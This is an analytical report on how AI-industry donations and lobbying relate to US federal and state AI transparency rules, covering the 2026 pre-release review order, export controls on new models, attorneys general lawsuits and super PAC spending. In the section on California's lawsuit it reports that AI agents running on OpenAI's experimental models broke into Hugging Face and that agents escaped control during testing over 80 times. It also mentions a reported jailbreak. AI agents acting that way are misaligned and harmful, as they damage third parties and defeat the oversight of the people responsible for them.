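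In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

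In both cases the federal government helped a company controlled by the Republicans' largest technology donor, but Trump had named Colorado's law in his order four months before xAI sued over it. The cases are weak evidence about transparency rules because neither law requires frontier developers to disclose how they test their models or manage catastrophic risks.

### Utah's HB 286

The White House acted more directly against a transparency bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, or HB 286, in early 2026. It would have required developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations to publish safety and child-protection plans, protected employees who report dangers, and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously.

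White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia not to proceed. On 12 February they wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", The Next Web reported. They suggested no changes that would make it acceptable, and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia said it was especially important to defend states' rights when a fellow Republican was in power.

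HB 286 is the clearest case in the federal campaign of officials blocking a transparency rule, and the one that Trump's stated reasons explain least well. The bill contained no ban on releasing models and no rule about bias, and its threshold excluded almost every start-up. Levy described it as modelled on the California and New York laws, so large developers could have reused much of their paperwork. It also dealt partly with child safety, which Trump had exempted from his planned federal law.

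The remaining objection is to states regulating AI developers at all. Someone who wants Congress to set a single standard could coherently hold that position. It would also suit a donor who feared that a law in a Republican state would make such laws respectable in others. A one-sentence letter is not enough to establish whether the wish for a single standard or the donor's concern mattered more, or whether anyone outside government asked for the letter.

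The companies had little to gain from defeating this bill, since they already had to publish similar plans in California. Its defeat did not deter Illinois legislators of both parties from approving a stricter bill almost unanimously. The White House had more influence where Republicans controlled the legislature. In Florida, the Republican House speaker cited Trump's position when his chamber refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill.

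### What the $1.1 billion tally counts

The largest figure in this debate comes from *Robo-Trump*, which Rick Claypool wrote for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen shortly before Trump signed the order. He calculated that "Big Tech" had spent more than $1.1 billion to influence federal policy since the start of the 2024 election cycle, and he presented this spending as an explanation for the effort to remove state AI laws.

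Executives and investors spent $764.5 million on politics, technology companies spent $314 million on federal lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025, and companies and individuals gave $48.6 million towards Trump's inauguration and his new White House ballroom.

Claypool counted spending on every subject, and most of it had no particular connection with state AI laws. Musk accounts for $351 million, largely from the 2024 election. The lobbying total includes companies such as Samsung and eBay. The ballroom money includes $22 million that Google paid to settle a lawsuit Trump brought against it. About a quarter of the political spending did not favour Republicans, including $50 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gave to Democrats and is a major funder of AI safety work.

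Counting only the backers of Leading the Future (Andreessen, Horowitz, their firm and Brockman) gives $188.7 million, or about 17% of Claypool's total. Even this figure is probably too high, because it includes money for other causes the investors support, such as cryptocurrency.

The entry for Brockman shows how quickly such tallies go out of date. Claypool listed $50 million, almost certainly the Brockmans' full pledge to Leading the Future, but the group received only half of that. Claypool also could not have known about the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., which MAGA Inc. had not yet disclosed. The two errors cancel out, so the total for Brockman is right, but the recipient of half the money is wrong, which matters more than the total for a claim about the president.

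The tally also leaves out state lobbying and most spending by nonprofits that do not name their donors. The Next Web later described the figure as more than $1 billion spent by the industry "to prevent states from regulating AI", a much bigger claim than Claypool's tables support.

### Donors' money and the president's own position

The Brockmans' gift came about three months before the order. The Lever had already paired the same gift with the withdrawal of the reporting rule, but AI companies had not asked Commerce to abandon that rule. Pairing the gift with the order is somewhat more persuasive in one respect, because the president's decision was in line with what the donor was known to want. Leading the Future, which Brockman also funded, openly wanted federal law to replace state laws.

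Trump also took a political risk. Republican governors such as DeSantis and Utah's Spencer Cox defended the states' right to regulate AI, and Congress had declined to act. Trump proceeded anyway, so he must care about the subject or about the people who care about it.

But Trump had taken this position before the gift. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, and it asked the FCC to examine whether such rules interfered with its work. The December order turned both ideas into instructions. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also supported override and had a formal role in carrying out most of the order. The gift cannot have given Trump the idea, though it may have made him act sooner or push harder.

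The source of the legal argument in Trump's order is also hard to establish. On 2 September 2025, eleven days after Andreessen and Horowitz first gave to Leading the Future, their firm published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). The paper argued that the Constitution prevents states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted, and applied this to AI bills in California and New York. The order makes the same argument. Government lawyers may have taken the argument from the firm, but it rests on a long-established doctrine that any of them would have known.

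The largest gifts after the 2024 election went to the president's super PAC, and the president did what the donors wanted while senators did not. One would expect this if the donations influenced policy, but also if Trump already agreed with the donors while senators had to answer to governors and voters at home and face re-election.

The slow follow-up counts somewhat against the first explanation. If the donors had bought a serious effort to remove state disclosure laws, Commerce would have had strong reason to publish its list, since the FCC's standard and the funding threat both depended on it. Six months after the order, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had lost any requirements because of it. Once published, the list will be a better test than the order's date. If it concentrates on disclosure laws that the donors opposed and includes few Colorado-style bias rules, Trump's stated priorities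 will explain it less well.

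## The pre-release review order postponed in May 2026 and signed in June

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order creating a government review of the most powerful new AI models before their release. He called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, then signed an almost identical order twelve days later. Reporters found out who had spoken to him around the time of the decision, so this case shows more about access than the dates of donations can. Nobody has found out the same for the reporting rule or for Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act.

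### What the draft would have done

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft in full. Most of it directed federal agencies to protect their computers and hire security staff, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws. One section, on AI developers, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 90 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that would also get it early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory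 licensing.

The draft counted the 90 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, though most journalists described them as counting back from its public release. The release to partners would normally come first, so the public could have waited longer than 90 days. But the draft said "up to" 90 days, so a company could also have offered only a week.

The order was the closest thing the administration had drafted to a replacement for the reporting rule, though it was not strictly a transparency rule, because a developer could decline and give the government nothing. It went further than the reporting rule in one way, since the NSA could have tested the models themselves, while the Commerce Department would have read companies' answers to its questions.

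The Commerce Department already had agreements with leading developers for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models before release, and the draft would mainly have extended that arrangement, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). The two legal scholars warned that a company that took part would ship later than one that didn't, that CAISI might not keep up with the pace of releases, and that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to favour particular firms. They thought the threat of cyberattacks justified accepting these drawbacks.

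### Who spoke to Trump

The White House sent invitations on Wednesday 20 May for a ceremony the next afternoon, and some executives were already flying to Washington when the White House cancelled it. Trump told reporters on Thursday morning that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said America was leading China and everybody else in AI, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

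Four news outlets drew on their own sources to report what changed Trump's mind. The accounts are Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), and a report by Semafor. They agree that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, helped to stop the order, but differ about Elon Musk and the head of Meta, Mark Zuckerberg.

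| Outlet | Sacks | Musk and Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Called Trump on Thursday morning | Not named, though some other industry leaders were opposed |
| Axios | Spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Spoke to Trump in the same period |
| Washington Post | Spoke to Trump before the decision | Spoke to Trump on Thursday afternoon, after the decision, according to one source |
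| Semafor | Helped persuade the White House | Helped persuade the White House, by appealing to economic advisers and the vice president's staff; no times given |

Musk wrote on X that the claim was false, that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still didn't know what was in the order. *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP story in The Standard, reports that Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

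Musk and Zuckerberg had reason to deny persuading Trump to postpone the order. The Post's article opens by saying that calls from industry leaders helped persuade him, but one of its own sources also placed the two men's calls after the postponement. The source added that after the afternoon calls Trump told his staff that the order could not move forward. Musk and Zuckerberg may therefore have made Trump more committed to a postponement that they did not cause. There is much better evidence that Sacks caused it. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it".

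Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory, perhaps under a later president. White House officials replied that companies could still release minor updates without delay and that the order would not bind future administrations. Earlier in the week, Sacks had told the drafters that he could accept the text, though he wanted a shorter window.

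Four people told Politico that the order was delayed partly because several chief executives could not come at such short notice. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation, which fits his record on AI since 2023.

### What the callers had given

Musk was the largest donor of the three, with more than $290 million for Republicans in 2024 and $5 million for MAGA Inc. in June 2025. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, confirmed in December 2024 that it had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024. The Post called Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies key political donors but gave no sums.

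The size of the gifts was a poor indicator of influence that day. Sacks clearly affected the decision, but he had advised Trump on AI until two months earlier, which easily explains his access without a donation. Musk had given far more but may not have spoken to Trump until the decision was made.

Some donors were also on the losing side. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the order. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given MAGA Inc. $25 million eight months earlier, five times as much as Musk gave the same group. Brockman may have disagreed with his company, since he also funded Leading the Future. But if Trump cancelled the signing to please donors, he had to choose between them.

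### The order of 2 June

The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because models kept getting more powerful. On 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on the order, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved it that night after deciding that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

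Apart from that window, the signed text (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) doesn't differ in substance from the leaked draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credited Sacks with making the review voluntary and limiting it to advanced models, and reported that he had pushed for the clause against licensing. All three provisions were already in the May draft, so he either won them earlier or got credit for things he hadn't changed.

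Industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90, according to Politico, so they got about four-fifths of the cut they wanted. The concession was smaller than it looks, because the order did not require companies to offer the government any time at all. The same cut in a binding order would have counted as weakening it.

### The controls that followed

Officials had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, but they began restricting models well before then. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the administration imposed export controls, which limit who abroad may receive a technology, on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with Bessent. About two weeks later, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to roughly 20 government-approved partners. No US company had launched a frontier model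 on such terms before, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which summarised reporting by Politico. That same week, the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

Executives were referring to these controls when they told Politico that the crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. One called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". The comparison with Biden is fair up to a point. His officials had planned export controls on some model weights but had never tried to block a release at home, and the reporting rule would only have required companies to answer questions.

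The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, had asked for a lighter reporting rule in 2024. Paul Lekas, speaking for the group, now saw "a real need for a formal process" and wanted the federal government to set one out in an order or a law. He said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for such rules. But an adviser who works with the large developers described them as "walking on eggshells" because they feared that lobbying too hard would bring more controls.

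The Next Web described the people complaining as those who had paid for Trump's deregulation. But Politico granted at least some of the executives anonymity, so outsiders cannot match them with a list of donors. Officials' restriction of OpenAI, whose president was among Trump's largest donors, is better evidence.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without the order the government would keep controlling models case by case, on unpublished terms. It continued to do so after the order was signed. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, who told Politico that the vetting was "not voluntary at all". Sacks was right that the government might soon make review compulsory in practice, but it did so through export controls and private pressure, before the framework he had resisted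 existed.

The administration also lacked the kind of information it had chosen not to collect. Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's built-in safeguards. Biden's order had called for companies to share the results of tests for this kind of weakness. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, government and industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to cause alarm, and one source thought a common scale might have avoided the export controls. CAISI, which could have developed such a scale, had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do what Trump's AI plan asked of it.

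### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The administration eased the restrictions within weeks. On 26 June it let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. In July both OpenAI and Anthropic got the government's go-ahead to widely release their latest models, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Sam Altman called the talks with the government "a very productive process". By then the government was also negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

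Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it, and they classified its benchmarks and thresholds. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified, but that the White House would not say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed a 4 August meeting with industry but gave no details of the framework's contents.

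In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

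The public therefore knows less about this system than about the reporting rule, which never got beyond a proposal. The Commerce Department had published that rule's threshold and topics, but under the new framework outsiders cannot tell which models officials want to see or what result would worry them. The largest developers know more, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals. That is an odd outcome for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who said in 2024 that they would support any candidate who backed small technology companies.

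### Lasting policy or access

OpenAI faced these controls nine months after the Brockmans' gift. This is fairly strong evidence that gifts did not buy lasting policy, though donors might still have received gentler treatment than other companies.

Some evidence supports that weaker claim. In May the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the first Mythos model. It paid less attention to OpenAI's similar programme for GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, according to Kahn. In June Anthropic had to pull a model from the market, while OpenAI only had to limit a launch. Anthropic had donated to the campaign for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's president had donated to MAGA Inc.

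This is the closest thing to a comparison group in this case, but it is a poor one. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Thierer thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The dispute with the Pentagon could explain that priority even if donations played no part.

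The events fit better with the idea that gifts buy access. A donor who gets a hearing at the right moment may win a delay or a softer text, then lose those gains when other people reach the president. In a 2024 podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Andreessen and Horowitz complained that they had been unable to meet President Biden and described a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article and is hostile to both men, concluded that access had been their aim all along.

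But Anthropic had access too. White House officials invited its leaders to the signing and later showed the company the draft framework, in the same months that the administration was fighting it in court and restricting its models. Building one of the few models that worried the government was evidently enough to get access. The access explanation would be more convincing if officials had listened to donors but refused to listen to similar companies that hadn't donated.

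Officials' interest in a review began with Mythos, so donations do not explain that either. Soon after Anthropic announced the model in April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about its hacking ability, Fortune (2026) reported. Bessent then led much of the government's response and helped revive the order. He was worried about banks and infrastructure, and the calls that stopped the signing in May did not remove that worry.

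Trump also faced pressure from his own voters. In the week of the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him to require tests of powerful models. A poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

Trump's own opinions could explain why he postponed the order after a call about China and signed it twelve days later after a meeting about cyberattacks. Horowitz recalled him saying at the 2024 dinner that AI "is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". If he believed both, each conversation might well have swayed him.

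## Donations to attorneys general and spending on candidates

State attorneys general enforce the transparency rules that survived in California and New York. They can sue a developer that ignores its own safety framework or hides an incident, but they choose which cases to bring. If California's attorney general never sued, companies would have much less reason to obey SB 53, even if the law itself didn't change. AI companies have given money to the political committees that help elect attorneys general.

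### Gifts to both parties' associations

The Democratic Attorneys General Association and the Republican Attorneys General Association are national committees that raise money for their parties' candidates for attorney general. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Sludge in July, used the associations' tax filings to show that technology companies developing AI models had given the two more than $2 million since the start of 2025. Over half of that had arrived in the few months before publication.

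| Donor | To the Democratic association | To the Republican association |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $75,000 (April 2025), $125,000 (March 2026) | $75,000 (May 2025) |
| Google | $50,000 (November 2025), $250,000 (June 2026) | $250,000 (second quarter of 2026), plus gifts in 2025 |
| Amazon | $125,000 (June 2025), $30,000 (October 2025), $125,000 (June 2026) | $125,000 (second quarter of 2026), plus gifts in 2025 |
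| Meta | $5,000 (November 2025), $200,000 (April 2026) | $200,000 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | None | $250,000 (6 May 2026) |
| xAI | $25,000 (4 May 2026) | None |

Google, Amazon and Meta each gave the same amount to both associations in the second quarter of 2026, so they were probably seeking goodwill from whoever held office rather than a win for one party. The sums are small compared with the other gifts in this debate. OpenAI's $200,000 to the Democratic association is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc., and the association can divide its money among many candidates. Google's June gift was ten times as large as each of its two gifts in 2020, but Moore found that Meta's and Amazon's giving to the Democrats was comparable to past years. Neither association responded to Moore's questions.

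### What the attorneys general did

In two of the three best-known state lawsuits against AI companies, the official sued a donor to their own association. Florida's James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, about a year after OpenAI's gift to the Republican association. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleged that the company had concealed safety risks, especially to children and teenagers. Kentucky's Russell Coleman, also a Republican, had sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January over harms to children. Moore listed no gift from Character.AI to either association.

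California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, eight months after the company's latest gift to the Democratic association. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on OpenAI's experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Part of the case concerns disclosure. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

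OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press, 2026). At least eight states were already suing the company over harms from ChatGPT.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, but he may have chosen the older laws because SB 53, as signed, covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt. If so, legislators' cuts to the bill in September 2025 protected OpenAI more in this case than its gifts to the association did.

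Bonta had also approved something OpenAI wanted, its conversion into a more conventional for-profit business. He and Delaware's attorney general gave their approval in October 2025, six months after the company's first gift to the Democratic association, having pressed it for changes. Neither the approval nor the lawsuit is enough on its own to show whether such gifts work.

xAI donated during its own lawsuit against a transparency rule. In December 2025 the company sued Bonta to block AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers disclose what data they train on. Weeks later Bonta ordered xAI to stop its Grok model from producing sexual deepfakes. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the disclosure law, and xAI made its first gift to the Democratic association in May. The lawsuit was still going on in July. A settlement that narrowed the law would be suspicious after such a gift,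 though $25,000 is a tiny sum for a company of its size.

### The suits nobody filed

These lawsuits show that a donation does not guarantee protection, but they cannot show how often donations prevent a suit. If donations dissuaded half of the attorneys general who would otherwise have sued an AI company, the other half would still sue, and the public would see donors being taken to court, just as it does now. Lawsuits that were never filed would leave no complaint, and often no record that anyone had considered one.

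Finding them would require a list of cases that officials could have brought, including public complaints and investigations closed without action. Much of this is confidential. Joint actions are more useful because outsiders can see who did not join. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general signed a letter warning AI companies about chatbots and children. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The second group may be smaller simply because confronting one company is harder than signing a general warning. But a researcher could check whether the officials who did not join had received more election help from their association than colleagues of the same party who did.

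### The campaign against Alex Bores

Fortune (2025) reported that when Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it planned to oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. A legislator who was thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill then had to consider the risk of millions of dollars in hostile advertising. If the threat was believable, it could deter the legislator without the network spending anything in their district.

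The network tried to deter other lawmakers by opposing Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. It spent $8.2 million against him, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of federal filings. That was nearly all its spending against candidates in the 2026 elections. It spent its other $29.4 million supporting candidates, including $18.8 million on Republicans.

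By then Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act as signed, and CNBC reported that it opposed Bores in large part because he had pushed for a stronger version. Its campaign therefore makes more sense as a way to keep him out of Congress, or to warn other politicians, than as an attack on the law. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, the signal was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target.

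But three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First alone spent about $15 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's combined total of $21.3 million for the two main networks implies a slightly lower figure for Public First.

In the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to support him. The effect of Leading the Future's $8.2 million is impossible to isolate from that of the other spending. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, so the network did not gain a friendlier vote in Congress when its target lost.

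Other legislators could draw opposite lessons from the race, because sponsoring a strict bill had brought Bores an expensive attack but also more than twice as much money in support. The attack did not stop states from passing AI laws. Moore cited a New York University tally of about 109 state AI laws in 2026 by mid-July, compared with around 100 in all of 2025. Fear of similar attacks might still have made those laws milder, but the tally does not measure their strictness. Leading the Future also concentrated on Congress, so many state legislators had little to fear from it. Any effect on state bills might come instead from two groups that spend on state elections, to which Meta has committed $65 million.

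### The 2026 results

CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Most of the winners would probably have won without the networks' support, because super PACs of this kind tend to support favourites.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed how much backing favourites can inflate a win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which it backed the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

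AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reported. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost in November. The table shows five races from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but the South Carolina sum comes from the tracker. At least some of the money went to the primary in every race except Colorado's.

| Race | AI money | November result |
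|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
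| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

Public First got what it wanted in Colorado, where Evans had supported Trump's order against state AI laws. But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. The advertisements also appealed to party loyalty. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who saw these were hardly judging AI regulation, although the candidates would have known who was helping them.

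Leading the Future largely avoided the races that might have proved its power. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance and that its defeats have reduced that leverage. The same is probably true of Leading the Future. But Hochul and other officials who weakened rules in 2025 did so before these results, knowing how well Fairshake had done in 2024.

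### The House Democrats' AI commission

The Democratic victory made the five House members drafting the party's AI plan more important. In December 2025 the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs and Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone as ex officio co-chairs. Using campaign finance records, Goldstein (2026) found that the commission's members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Goldstein wrote in the investigation, *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, published by The Lever, that the spending seemed intended to shape the party's AI policy.

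"AI-linked" money came from donors with different aims. Foushee received $1.6 million in support from Public First, the network that favours stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). White's *Election results* records that Gottheimer received $512,385 from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, urged Gottheimer and four other Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's support.

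The commission's leaders present it as tough on the industry. Jeffries told ABC that it would produce "an aggressive framework" for Congress. In June its co-chairs refused to support the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would override some state AI laws. They wrote in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, 2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Their refusal is some evidence that donors do not control the commission, although opposing a bill is easier than writing one. Lieu told the Miami Herald that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of 2026.

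### Choosing allies or changing minds

Some of the commission's leaders were friendly to the industry before the 2026 super PAC money arrived. On the day Jeffries announced the commission, Sludge (2025) reported that they had some of the deepest ties to technology companies among House Democrats, including shares, campaign contributions and support for Republican-backed deregulation bills. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, added in a letter to Jeffries that Lieu had publicly cautioned against regulating AI quickly and that Gottheimer used to work for Microsoft. The super PACs may have rewarded members who already agreed with them.

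Supporting allies can still change policy by putting more of them in office, but only where the money affects who wins. In a safe seat, it rarely affects the general election but is more likely to affect the primary. In March, for example, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of two Republicans who won primaries in safe Texas districts. A researcher could estimate the effect by comparing the AI votes of members from districts where the network's candidate narrowly won the primary with those of members from districts where its candidate narrowly lost.

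To test whether money changes the minds of people already in office, researchers could compare their votes, bills and public statements before and after a network first helped or threatened them, then check whether similar members whom the networks ignored shifted as much. Retiring legislators would be a good comparison group for testing the effect of fear, because a super PAC cannot defeat them at the next election. If legislators running again dropped strict AI bills after the attack on Bores while those retiring kept theirs, fear of the network would be a likely reason.

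Companies' access to staff would complicate this comparison. Sludge reported that aides to the commission's co-chairs were among a dozen congressional staff who travelled to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. A member might change position because of what an aide heard there rather than because of campaign money.

The commission's framework will allow a small version of the test. If Gottheimer endorses weaker disclosure duties than he supported before 2026, and similar Democrats whom the networks did not help do not, his donors may have influenced him. For Foushee, a shift toward her donors' position would mean endorsing stricter duties.

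## Officials who move between government and AI companies

David Sacks influenced federal AI policy mainly as an official, and more visibly than most donors did. A longtime technology investor, he advised President Trump for 14 months while remaining a partner in his own venture capital firm. Careers like his make it harder to judge the effect of donations, because an official who comes from an industry, or hopes to work in it, may weaken a rule without receiving a gift.

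People who move between government and AI companies can also be political donors. Sacks gave $1 million in 2022 to a super PAC supporting JD Vance's Senate campaign, and a fundraiser he hosted for Trump in June 2024 brought in $12 million, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025).

### How a career might affect a rule

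Past ties may lead an official to favour a former employer, old colleagues or companies in which the official still owns shares. If so, the official's decisions should help those companies more than their rivals, and the favouritism should weaken once the official sells the shares. In a transparency rule, this favouritism might appear as an exemption that suits a former employer.

Officials who hope to work in industry may be lenient towards companies that could hire them, especially as they get closer to leaving government. The same hope can also make officials stricter, because companies that face demanding rules pay well for people who understand those rules. An official can therefore become more employable by writing such rules or by showing skill in enforcing them.

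**Expertise and a shared outlook** affect decisions even when the official has nothing to gain. Someone who has run safety tests at an AI company knows which results are worth requesting and which a company can easily make look good, but may also have adopted the company's view of which risks matter. If this explanation is right, officials will act on views they held before taking office and keep them after leaving. Rules would not necessarily be weaker overall, because a start-up investor and a former safety researcher bring different views into government.

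Most decisions fit more than one of these explanations. The informative ones fit some but not others, such as when an official acts against a former employer's wishes but in line with long-held opinions.

### David Sacks in the White House

Trump named Sacks his AI and cryptocurrency "czar" in December 2024. Sacks agreed to serve only if he could keep working at Craft Ventures, the firm he founded in 2017, and the White House made him a special government employee. GAO, the federal audit office, defines such an employee as someone who performs temporary duties for no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. Sacks took no government salary.

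Federal law bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in matters in which they have a financial interest. The White House can waive this rule if it judges the interest "not so substantial" as to affect the official's work. It gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The cryptocurrency waiver excused "any conflict of interest" in matters affecting the digital asset industry as a whole, according to the memo quoted by The Lever.

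Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency assets, at least $85 million of which was Sacks's own. His remaining private stakes in that industry made up less than 3.8% of his investments. These figures come from the waiver and a news report on it, which Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She objected that his financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside government could check what the waiver said.

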